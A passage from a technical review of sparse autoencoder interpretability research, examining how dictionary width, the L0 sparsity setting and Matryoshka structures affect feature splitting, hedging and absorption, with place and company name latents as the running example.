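Most of these arguments describe the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. Plascencia trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on 256 synthetic features in 64 dimensions, with up to half of the features appearing only together with a parent. Plascencia counted a latent as a merge if it was almost exactly a combination of two features, with a weight of at least 0.1 on each, and its cosine with each was at most 0.9. Plascencia found no merges in 200 runs of a fixed protocol or in 3,300 further runs with a faster training method, including 1,100 in which the SAE had only 128 latents for the 256 features.

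The latents also matched the features poorly. No run recovered all the features, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. In the 200 protocol runs, the typical cosine between a feature and its closest latent was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, and the share of latents that were active was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference, so slow training doesn't explain the result.

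This is evidence against assuming that a trained SAE will contain the pairs that theory predicts, but it is a weak test of hedging. Each child feature accompanied its parent only 1 time in 32, so by the earlier calculation, a latent for the parent would include only about 3% as much of the child as of the parent, far below the weight of 0.1 needed to count as a merge. The latent in the 80/20 example would not count either, because its cosine of 0.99 with the place activation would make it a successful match for places.

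Plascencia's SAEs were also much less sparse than those researchers use on language models. Between 23% and 48% of their latents were active on a typical sample, compared with about 0.09% for the Gemma SAE that contains the Chick-fil-A latent. If SAEs on language models behave even partly like these, a latent that fires on places and companies may also contain small amounts of many other features, which would make it harder to recognise as a blend of the two.

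## What happens when the dictionary is widened?

As a dictionary gets wider, narrower latents tend to replace broad ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Latents also blend correlated features less, although experiments have not found a width at which the blending stops. Wide dictionaries also have problems, one of which can make an SAE seem to have separated places from companies when it has only given the best-known names their own latents.

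### How one latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues described splitting in the SAEs they trained on a one-layer model. With 512 latents, a single latent fired on all text in base64, a code that writes binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three covered the same text. One fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third fired on base64 that encoded ordinary text, a pattern the researchers recognized only after decoding the strings. With 16,384 latents, many more covered the same text.

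The split between letters and digits matches a real difference in what the model predicts. The tokenizer usually joins neighbouring digits into one token, so one token of digits rarely directly follows another. The digit latent therefore gave digits much less weight as the next token than the letter latent did.

Latents for place names split in the same way. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. The largest also had latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, close in direction to one for the Golden Gate Bridge. However, the paper does not describe a latent for both places and companies that split in a larger SAE.

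Wider SAEs also learn latents with no broader version in the smaller ones. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in the two larger SAEs, but nothing related among the nearest latents in the smallest.

Bricken and colleagues found that latents at one width could both split and merge to form the latents at the next width. So a latent for German companies in a wide SAE could come from both a "Germany" latent and a "company" latent in a narrower one.

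### Blurred features or a divided one?

There are two ways to read these results, and they disagree about what a broad name latent in a narrow SAE represents.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model has clusters of similar features whose directions lie close together. A small dictionary can't give each feature its own latent, so it learns one that roughly approximates the cluster, while an unlimited dictionary would learn one for each feature. If this is right, a latent that fires on both places and companies may combine two features, which a wider dictionary would separate.

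The other possibility is that the model has one feature, and a wide SAE splits it because more specific latents reduce the training loss. The narrow SAE's latent would then be a general one, and the latents that replace it in the wide SAE would be partly a product of the training objective. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give reasons to take this seriously in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which casts doubt on whether an SAE of any size finds a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further.

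The directions of the latents don't show whether a broad latent blurs several concepts together or faithfully represents a general one. The comments on Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* include an example from GPT-2 small. An SAE with 768 latents had one for weekdays, while an SAE with 49,152 had latents for individual days. The weekday latent pointed close to the average of the single-day latents. A blur of the days would point that way, but so would a faithful "weekday" latent if the parts that distinguish the days cancel out in the average.

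The same ambiguity applies to names. In the earlier notation, a single latent learns the average of a place (e + u) and a company (e + v), which is e + ½u + ½v. If u and v point in opposite directions, this average is exactly e, the direction of a general "named entity" latent.

The words a latent promotes are better evidence than its direction that a split reflects a distinction in the model. In the smallest dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for "the" in mathematical writing that promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem". At 16,384 latents, a narrower version for machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier". A language model probably predicts different words after a town than after a firm, so the model itself, and not only the SAE, likely distinguishes places from companies. It is harder to be confident that the model has eleven separate features for San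 Francisco.

Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for "the" in different subjects, and conceded that the L1 penalty might be pushing the SAE towards too many narrow latents. They thought that the model did represent some combinations, such as "the" in physics text, because this allows sharper predictions than adding separate effects for "the" and "physics". They also acknowledged that there might be no correct number of features to find.

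### Measuring the blending that remains

*Feature Hedging* gives a way to measure blending without a list of the model's true features. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, giving that feature its own latent should remove that part from the existing one. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on 250 million tokens and made a second version with 64 extra latents. They then trained both on the same additional 250 million tokens, so that any systematic difference between them would come from the extra latents.

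They call the result the hedging degree:

h = (1/L) Σᵢ ( ‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_rand δᵢ‖ )

L is the number of original latents. For latent i, δᵢ is its decoder direction in the extended SAE minus its direction in the SAE without extra latents, with both directions scaled to length 1. P_new keeps only the part of δᵢ that lies in the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions. P_rand does the same for 64 random directions. The comparison with random directions matters because Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers per activation, and 64 random directions in that space capture about a sixth of a typical vector's length by chance.

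The metric uses decoder directions to distinguish hedging from absorption, in which a broad latent stops firing where a narrower one fires instead. Absorption changes the broad latent's encoder but not its decoder direction.

An invented example shows what the metric measures. Suppose an SAE has one latent for names, pointing along 2e + u + v. A new latent then takes over companies and points along e + v, while the old one becomes a place latent and turns to point along e + u. The old latent's direction changes by 0.52, and the component of that change along the new latent has length 0.37.

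Chanin and colleagues measured the hedging degree on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. It fell steeply as width increased and was far higher at 4,096 latents and below than in the wider SAEs, but it was above zero for every SAE they tested, including the widest. The choice of layer made much less difference than width did.

This is good evidence that some blending remains in SAEs of a size researchers commonly use. The steepness of the fall is harder to interpret because the metric averages over all the original latents. Suppose each new latent takes something from five existing ones. Up to 320 latents would be affected, which could be every latent in a dictionary of 128 but at most 0.5% of a dictionary of 65,536. The average would then fall with width even if the affected latents were just as badly mixed.

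The metric also counts some changes that don't remove a mixture. If the old latent in the example had been a general latent, pointing purely along e, its turn towards e + u would still have a component of length 0.21 along the new company latent. Because the formula uses lengths, a latent that gains part of a new feature counts the same as one that loses it. h also depends on how many latents the researchers add. At a width of 8,192, it kept rising until they added about 250, so a value for 64 new latents has no absolute meaning.

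In a case study from the same paper, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents and continued training as before. The new latent learned to fire on links to CSS files, which set the style of a web page. The existing latent that had lost the most in the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and other files.

A broad latent had apparently contained part of a narrower feature and lost that part when the feature got its own latent. A latent for names might lose its company part in the same way. But the evidence is one example, which the researchers picked because it changed most, and they interpreted the two latents from the texts that activate them most strongly.

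### Separating two senses of one word

Minegishi and colleagues tested width more directly, with the sentence pairs described in the first section. The accuracy score in their test, PS-Eval, counts both kinds of pair, so an SAE must also keep the same top latent when the word's meaning stays the same. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. They trained SAEs of five widths on two layers of GPT-2 small:

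| Width | Accuracy at layer 4 | Accuracy at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 60.1% | 49.8% |
| 12,288 | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| 24,576 | 65.9% | 63.7% |
| 49,152 | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| 98,304 | 65.8% | 66.9% |

Wider SAEs did better, but with diminishing returns. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that accuracy levels off at around 49,152 latents, which suggests a best width for practical use. The evidence for a limit at that point is weak, because the fall at layer 4 is about ten sentence pairs and accuracy at layer 6 was still rising at the largest width.

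These SAEs were also not very sparse. At a width of 24,576, their standard SAE had 531 active latents on average, compared with about 43 for an SAE of the same width that Bussmann and Leask trained on a later layer of the same model. The accuracies may therefore be weak evidence about the sparser SAEs in general use.

Overall accuracy also combines two very different rates. A published SAE for GPT-2 small scored 66% overall. It had the same top latent for 94% of the pairs with one meaning, but different top latents for only 38% of the pairs with two meanings.

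The SAE may still separate the senses. A latent for the word "space" itself could be the strongest in both sentences, while weaker latents distinguish the gap between teeth from the place where astronauts walk. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that looking only at the strongest latent is a limitation of their test.

A word with two senses is also a different problem from a latent that fires on two categories. PS-Eval keeps the word the same and changes its meaning, whereas "Lisbon" and "Siemens" differ in both. An SAE could have clean latents for places and companies but fail a pair with Amazon the river and Amazon the retailer, because its strongest latent on "Amazon" responds to the word in any sense. Another SAE could pass that pair because its strongest latents are for rivers and online shopping, yet also have a weaker latent that fires on every place and company. So a good score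 on PS-Eval would not show that an SAE keeps the two categories apart.

### Moving latents from one SAE to another

Bussmann and Leask asked whether a wider SAE learns anything new or just describes the same information more finely. They trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which is also the layer of the broad name latents whose labels appeared earlier. For each latent in the 1,536 SAE, they found the latent in the 768 SAE with the most similar decoder direction. They called a latent "novel" if the cosine was 0.7 or less, and a "reconstruction" latent if it was higher. They then added each latent to the smaller SAE, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error:

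| Type of latent | Number | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents fired on "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, fired on words such as "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, which means it had missed some information altogether.

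The reconstruction latents mostly raised the error because the smaller SAE already accounted for what they represent, so adding them counted it twice. This makes the test a poor guide to whether a wider SAE has separated two categories. Consider again a small SAE whose only name latent is the blend 2e + u + v, with places and companies equally common:

| Latents for names | Error on a place | Error on a company | Average |
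|---|---|---|---|
| the blend | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| the blend and an added place latent | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| a place latent and a company latent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The added latent is e + u and fires only on places. Its cosine with the blend is 0.87, so it would count as a reconstruction latent. Adding it doubles the average error, but replacing the blend with separate latents for places and companies eliminates the error. A reconstruction latent can therefore represent a distinction that the smaller SAE lacked.

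Swapping latents avoids the double counting. Leask and colleagues linked latents from two SAEs when their cosine similarity exceeded the threshold, then replaced the smaller SAE's latents in each connected group with the larger SAE's. They went from 768 latents to 12,288 in steps. Adding novel latents increased the average number of active latents, while swapping the others usually reduced it. Both changes lowered the error on average, although most individual swaps raised it in earlier experiments by Bussmann and Leask.

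Extra width also helps less and less. The first doubling in the GPT-2 series, from 768 to 1,536 latents, reduced the error by 18%, while the last, from 49,152 to 98,304, reduced it by 5%. The average number of active latents stayed between 42 and 44 at widths of 3,072 and above, so weaker sparsity does not explain the gains over that range.

### Latents that combine other latents

A wide SAE can also combine features that a smaller one keeps separate. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent every coloured shape with six latents, two of which fire at a time. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Only one latent then has to fire at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours the larger set, even though it contains no new information.

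Something similar could happen with names. With 50 countries and four types of entity, 54 latents are enough if two fire on each name, but 200 are needed if only one does. In the smaller SAE, a "Germany" latent would fire on both Munich and Siemens. In the larger one, "German city" and "German company" latents might replace it. The lists of examples would look cleaner, but the SAE would have replaced a general latent rather than one that mixed unrelated concepts. A researcher looking for everything connected with Germany would then have to find several latents instead of one.

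Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training meta-SAEs, which break down the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts that represent scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. The parts often resembled latents from smaller SAEs. So a "Siemens" latent and a "Munich" latent could each have a clean list of examples and still share a "Germany" part in their decoder directions.

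### Latents that stop firing on familiar cases

Splitting alone doesn't necessarily make an SAE hard to read. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent that fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another that fires on those starting with an uppercase "L". Both are easy to describe, and together they cover the letter. Absorption is a worse problem because it leaves a broad latent with exceptions missing from its description.

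In a toy model with four perpendicular features, an SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently. In a second version of the data, one feature, the child, appeared only together with another, the parent. The parent's latent then stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent added both features' directions to the reconstruction.

The sparsity pressure described in the previous section causes this. If a New York latent also supplies the "place" direction, the place latent can stay inactive, and the autoencoder reconstructs the input just as well with one active latent instead of two.

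Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a published SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on most tokens that start with "S", but not on "short", even though the model can spell the word. A separate latent for "short" fires instead. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction.

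Ablation confirmed this. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's preference for the correct first letter. After the part of the latent along the "starts with S" direction was taken out, removing the rest had no significant effect.

*A is for Absorption* reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the width or sparsity was not enough to prevent it. *Feature Hedging* describes width as a tradeoff between hedging, which is worse in narrower SAEs, and absorption, which is worse in wider ones. Chanin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of absorption in which a latent for US cities doesn't activate on New York or Detroit because those cities have their own latents, but the measurements in *A is for Absorption* are of first letters rather than places.

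Absorption could still mislead a test on place and company names. Suppose a latent in a narrow SAE fires on New York, Toyota, a small town and a local builder. In a wider SAE, New York and Toyota get their own latents, and the mixed latent stops firing on both. If the test used only famous names, the mixed latent would seem to have disappeared, even though it still fired on the town and the builder. The test would need obscure names as well.

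Absorption may also partly explain why the broad name latent in the widest GPT-2 dictionary fired much less often than the one in the dictionary half as wide. No one has checked whether the latent in the widest dictionary fails to fire on famous names, and the two latents may be unrelated.

### Is there a width at which places and companies separate?

No one seems to have measured one, and a single figure may not exist, because different names should separate at different widths. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE tends to have a latent for a specific concept if the concept is common enough in the training text. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories, one of which was cities. A concept had an even chance of its own latent at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that still fire. For the three SAEs, this works out roughly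 as follows:

| Width | Latents that never fire | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

Even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. By the same rule, a town that appears once in 50 million tokens would get its own latent only in a dictionary with close to 50 million live latents. A smaller SAE has to represent the town with broader latents, some of which might also fire on companies.

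The rule doesn't predict when those broader latents stop mixing the two categories. It applies to latents for single concepts, and Templeton and colleagues chose words with few other meanings. This choice would exclude names such as "Amazon", for which it is least clear what a dedicated latent should represent.

A width that worked for one model could easily be wrong for another. The number of live latents matters more than the nominal width, and that number depends on how well training goes. How often names appear depends on the training text, since business news would mention more companies than travel writing. The benefit of separating two categories also depends on the angle between their directions in the model, which may differ across models and layers.

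Some settings in the results above did not transfer between models. Leask and colleagues used a cosine threshold of 0.7 to match latents in GPT-2 but lowered it to 0.4 for Gemma. On PS-Eval, a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B scored 52%, barely better than chance, while one for GPT-2 small scored 66%. Those two SAEs differ in more than the model, so the model may not explain the whole gap, but Minegishi and colleagues conclude that researchers need to tune SAE settings for each model.

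Templeton and colleagues found that their three curves nearly coincided after they adjusted for the number of live latents, which suggests that a threshold might carry over between SAEs of different widths. But all three SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same model with the same sparsity penalty.

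## How does the sparsity setting change the mixing?

Making an SAE sparser doesn't always make its latents purer. If too few latents can be active at once, training lowers the reconstruction error by blending features that occur together, even when the dictionary has room for every feature. Many published SAEs are probably sparse enough for this to happen. The effect on place names and company names probably also depends on the SAE's width.

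Some evidence supports the opposite view. Gao and colleagues described the latents of GPT-2 small by the short token patterns that activate them, and these descriptions worked best for SAEs with many latents and few active ones. In the Gemma results on named entities described earlier, the sparser SAE at each width also had the higher separability score. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. As they raised L0, latents missed fewer cases of their feature but fired more often when it was absent.

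But a latent that rarely fires has few chances to fire on the wrong thing, whatever its decoder direction contains. SAEs with more latents active per token did better on two other measures used by Gao and colleagues. Their single latents predicted known properties of the text better, and removing one latent affected fewer of the model's outputs. Both measures got worse at an L0 of 512, where many latents fired on a large share of tokens.

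### Too few active latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of samples. The average number of active features per sample was therefore two, which they call the true L0 of the data. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four, and those four were otherwise uncorrelated.

They trained BatchTopK SAEs with five latents, because BatchTopK sets the average L0 over a batch, which can be fractional. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for four of the features each gained part of the fifth, but none of the other three. This SAE had started from the correct solution, so training had moved it away. Mixing increased as they lowered L0 to 1.7, and below that the latents barely resembled the features.

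The next experiment used 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed, and the latents for common features were the most mixed. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixed but many were correct.

Setting L0 too low also causes a different kind of error from setting it too high. An earlier LessWrong post, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, describes an experiment with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed the feature that correlated with all the others into every other latent. At 6, the latents were slightly wrong but showed no such pattern, and at 8 most of them were badly wrong. The post attributes the errors at 6 and 8 to the extra active latents, which allow many ways to reconstruct the data perfectly, so training may settle on any of them.

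An SAE that starts too sparse can keep wrong latents even after its L0 is corrected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs on the 50-feature data, one starting at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2, and moved both to the correct L0 over 25,000 steps. The first ended with the correct features, but the second still had many wrong latents after 5,000 more steps at the correct L0. Longer training might have helped, but they suspect that the second SAE was stuck in a local minimum. If an SAE is too sparse, training a new one is therefore probably better than raising L0 and continuing, which may not separate features that have already merged.

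### Why the wrong dictionary has a lower error

At an L0 of 5 on the 50-feature data, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features, also limited to five active latents, had an error of 4.88. The average sample contains 11 features, so the true-feature dictionary has to leave out more than half of them, whereas blended latents can recover part of what is missing.

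A calculation based on the proof by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso shows how the blending begins. Suppose that features A and B are both present with a strength of 1, but only A's latent can fire. If that latent's direction tilts to include 0.1 of B for each unit of A, the error on this sample falls from 1 to 0.80. When A occurs alone, the tilt raises the error from 0 to only 0.01. If these are the only two cases, the tilt lowers the average error as long as the first is more than a twentieth as common as the second. A smaller tilt would help even if the first case were rarer, so the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum.

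The proof covers SAEs without offsets and doesn't explain all the experimental results. Its formula multiplies two positive strengths, so it always tilts A's latent towards B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that the tilt reverses for anti-correlated features, but the formula doesn't allow this. It also can't explain why uncorrelated features didn't mix in their five-feature model. The offsets in the trained SAEs may account for the difference, as they did in the experiments with a single latent.

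These results undermine a standard way of comparing SAEs. Researchers plot reconstruction error against L0 and favour the method with the lowest curve, as Gao and colleagues did when they compared TopK with L1. In the 50-feature data, the true dictionary had a higher error than a trained SAE whenever L0 was below 11. A training method that found the true features would therefore rank lower in such a comparison. Gao and colleagues had already noted that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent reconstructs everything perfectly but reveals no structure.

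### Choosing L0 from the decoder

No one knows the true L0 of a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the SAE's decoder. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions lie closer together, so the measure is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of latents:

c_dec = [2 / (h(h − 1))] × Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over all pairs i < j

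Here h is the number of latents and dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. Two latents for perpendicular features have a cosine of 0. If each direction has length 1 and includes the same third feature with a weight of 0.3, the cosine rises to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

To choose an L0, a researcher trains SAEs at a range of values and picks the one with the lowest c_dec. In the 50-feature data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed close to 11 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into 40 dimensions, where they could no longer all be perpendicular.

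They then tried the measure on two language models, using SAEs with 32,768 latents in the first and last rows of this table:

| Model and layer | Type of SAE | What c_dec suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | sharp rise below about 200, long flat region above |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | minimum at about 200 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | minimum at about 250 to 300 |
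| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | clear minimum, sharp rise below about 200 |

As an outside check on c_dec, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well a few latents could predict known properties of text in more than 100 tasks. Performance peaked just above the L0 at which c_dec began its sharp rise. At layer 5 of Gemma, the lowest c_dec was somewhere in the flat region, so the start of the rise was a better guide to the best L0 than the minimum. They recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong, especially low ones.

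Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found this kind of probing the most reliable of the six evaluations he audited. But when he compared four similar SAE designs using probes on 16 latents, a different design scored best in each of three training runs. The probing results therefore support the claim that an L0 of 10 is too low for Gemma, but they can't show whether 200 is better than 250.

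A high probing score also doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while holding their directions or firing patterns at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on a smaller probing test, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

The measure gives little information about any one latent. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so a few mixed latents would hardly change the average. The measure also counts some useful latents as mixed. In the earlier notation, a latent for places (e + u) and another for companies (e + v) have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain the shared name component, yet they separate the two categories perfectly.

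If the estimate for Gemma is roughly right, many public SAEs are too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the best L0 for layer 12 at about 200 to 250, but most of the SAEs they surveyed on Neuronpedia had an L0 below 100. Extending that conclusion to other models is a guess. For example, the SAE that contains the Chick-fil-A latent has an L0 of 121, but it was trained on a larger Gemma model and a different layer.

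### Width and L0 together

A narrow SAE needs a lower L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data. On an average sample, 7.6 of the 25 most common features are active, so the best L0 should be 7.6, and c_dec was lowest there. The latents were also cleanest near that value, but they still contained parts of the 25 features that had no latent, so correcting L0 doesn't remove the hedging caused by a dictionary that is too small.

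*SynthSAEBench* gives a less artificial example. Its data have 16,384 features, of which 34 are active on average, and the standard SAE has 4,096 latents. An L0 of 25 seemed to suit most of the SAEs.

This complicates the comparisons of width in the previous section. L0 was nearly constant at most widths in the GPT-2 series. If wider dictionaries need more active latents, the widest SAEs in that series were probably the furthest below their best L0, so the comparisons may understate the benefit of width.

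### L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

Different ways of limiting activity put different pressures on the latents. For example, suppose that "Lisbon" has the activation e + u, with both parts perpendicular and of length 1. An SAE can use separate latents for "name" and "place", or one latent that combines them:

| Method | Cost with separate latents | Cost with one combined latent |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (sum of activations) | 2 | 1.41 |
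| JumpReLU (number of active latents) | 2 | 1 |
| TopK with k = 1 (squared error) | 1 | 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 (squared error) | 0 | 0 |

L1 and JumpReLU penalties always favour the combined latent, though how strongly depends on λ. TopK favours it only if k is too small for both parts. BatchTopK works the same way, except that a name can use more active latents when other tokens in the batch have fewer features. These conclusions come from calculations for a single activation, and the evidence from trained SAEs is less complete.

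*Sparse but Wrong* didn't test L1. In the one-latent experiments described earlier, a stronger L1 penalty removed mixing between weakly correlated features, but not between a parent and its child. L1 also shrinks correct activations, which limits how strong the penalty can usefully be. The penalty lowers the best strength of each active latent by λ/2. In the first section's "Canada" example, reducing the company latent from 0.3 to 0 therefore requires a λ of 0.6, which also reduces the place latent from 2 to 1.7. TopK with k = 1 sets the company latent to 0 and leaves the place latent at 2.

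*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same difficulty in the small model Pythia-70M. The L1 penalty had to be large to suppress correlated features, and activations shrank by up to about 25% at an L0 of about 22. With TopK, nearly 14% of latents never fired. Dead latents make a dictionary effectively narrower, which could bring back some mixing.

Gao and colleagues introduced TopK for language-model SAEs partly to avoid this shrinkage and to set L0 directly. They also found signs of fewer spurious activations. At a similar L0, token-pattern descriptions of TopK latents matched more than 1.5 times as many of the latents' real activations as descriptions of ReLU latents did, with only slightly lower precision. This suggests that TopK latents fire more predictably, but it doesn't show that their decoder directions are less mixed.

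Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their BatchTopK results to hold for TopK because the methods are so similar, but Korznikov and colleagues found that the two performed very differently in one experiment. They packed 3,200 independent features into 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents at the true L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three features, though its reconstruction captured about two thirds of the variance. With more realistic, uneven frequencies, TopK recovered 43% of the features, compared with 7% to 9% for BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

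So the correct L0 doesn't guarantee correct latents. These features were independent, so correlation between them can't explain the failures. The failures may come from how tightly the features were packed or how training went. The failures also show that TopK and BatchTopK can behave very differently at the same L0.

JumpReLU behaved much like BatchTopK when L0 was too low, with a high c_dec and poor probing results on Gemma. *SynthSAEBench* also found almost equal accuracy for the two methods at L0s of 20 and 25. Its data include mutually exclusive features under a shared parent, as "place" and "company" might be under "name". But the scores are averages over all latents, so they don't show whether either method mixed such features.

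JumpReLU and BatchTopK differed more when L0 was high. On Gemma, JumpReLU's c_dec rose less than BatchTopK's, and its probing results were better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. At an L0 of 750, they saw signs that some BatchTopK latents fired too often and others too rarely. In the 50-feature data, a wide range of JumpReLU penalties also led to an L0 close to the true value, so a poorly chosen setting matters less with JumpReLU, at least on simple data.

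### When could a name latent and a type latent fire together?

No one has varied L0 and tested the resulting SAEs on place and company names, so the rest of this section is inference from invented activations.

If places are e + u and companies are e + v, a low L0 alone shouldn't merge them, because an SAE with one latent per category can reconstruct every name with only one latent active, as shown earlier. The SAE loses its general name latent but still distinguishes places from companies. The proof in *Sparse but Wrong* is consistent with this, because it requires features that are sometimes present together, as e and u are but u and v are not.

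If two latents can be active at once, a name latent and a place latent could both fire on "Lisbon". Together they would reconstruct the activation without error, but so would the single combined latent. A higher L0 therefore allows separate latents but doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder learns them.

The choice matters more if names have something else to represent besides their type. Take the previous section's example of 50 countries and four types of entity. Suppose that all 200 combinations are equally common, and that the country and type directions are perpendicular and of length 1. Three possible dictionaries give these errors:

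| Latents in the dictionary | Number | Error with one active | Error with two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| one per country and one per type | 54 | 1 | 0 |
| one per country, blended with all four types | 50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| one per combination | 200 | 0 | 0 |

With about 54 latents and one active at a time, the blended country latents do better than the clean ones. The "Germany" latent then fires equally on Munich and Siemens and adds a quarter of every type to both. No other latent fires to distinguish the city from the company, so in this case too low an L0 does merge places with companies.

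Allowing two active latents fixes this mixing without a wider dictionary, because a type latent can then fire alongside the "Germany" latent. Raising L0 should therefore help most when the dictionary is too narrow to have a latent for every combination but wide enough to have one for each separate part.

In a real model, "Munich" also has features for its spelling, grammar and context, and they compete for a limited number of active latents. A weak place latent could therefore fail to activate on "Munich" even if the SAE's average L0 is high enough.

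## Which added penalties or structures keep categories apart?

No one has yet shown that an added penalty or structure separates place names from company names. Most proposed methods target other failures, such as broad latents that stop firing on familiar cases, or several latents that represent nearly the same thing. Some are even likely to produce a latent that fires on every kind of name, along with narrower latents that distinguish places from companies.

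### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has to reconstruct each activation several times. It first uses only a small group of latents at the start of the dictionary, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. Its loss adds up the results:

loss = Σ βₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ), summed over the levels m

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, Sₘ is the penalty on their activity, and βₘ is the weight of that level. The standard version sets every weight to 1.

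This design targets absorption, in which a place latent might stop firing on New York because a New York latent fires instead. Suppose that "New York" is the sum of a place component and a component of its own, both of length 1 and perpendicular, and that only the place latent belongs to the inner level. The inner level's squared error on New York is then 1 if the place latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. The full dictionary can reconstruct the name perfectly either way, so an ordinary SAE can use one fewer active latent without increasing its error. A Matryoshka SAE that does the same is penalized for the larger error in the inner level.

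However, the inner level is a very narrow SAE, and Chanin and colleagues point out that this makes hedging worse. The earlier example shows why. Place names are e + u and company names are e + v, where e is the shared name component. Suppose that the inner level has one latent, the full dictionary has three, and two can fire on each name:

| Inner latent | Other latents | Error of the inner level | Error of the full dictionary |
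|---|---|---|---|
| e | u and v | 1 | 0 |
| 2e + u + v | u − v and v − u | 0.5 | 0 |

Any positive weight on the inner level favours the blend. The other two latents still separate the categories, since one fires only on places and the other only on companies. But their decoder directions are no longer pure, so steering with the place latent would also push the model away from companies.

A Matryoshka SAE is therefore more likely than an ordinary one to have a latent that fires on both place names and company names. The SAE still keeps the categories apart if later latents distinguish them, even when a latent near the start of the dictionary fires on both.

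Chanin and colleagues tried to make hedging and absorption cancel out. Hedging adds some of a child feature to the encoder direction of the parent's latent, while absorption subtracts some. They tested this on a parent feature active on 25% of samples, with three children that each accompanied it 15% of the time. The inner level had one latent. With a weight of 0 on that level, which gives an ordinary SAE, the parent's latent showed absorption. When the inner level alone determined that latent, it showed hedging. A weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result. However, they started the SAE at the correct solution, so the test shows that the right weight can preserve a good dictionary, not that training would find one.

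One weight can't suit every child. When the three children accompanied the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, the best weight was about 0.17. At that weight, the parent's latent still contained a little of the most common child and responded slightly too weakly to the rarest. If names behaved the same way and the training text mentioned places more often than companies, a general name latent would fire slightly too strongly on places and slightly too weakly on companies, so it could look like an uneven mixture of the two.

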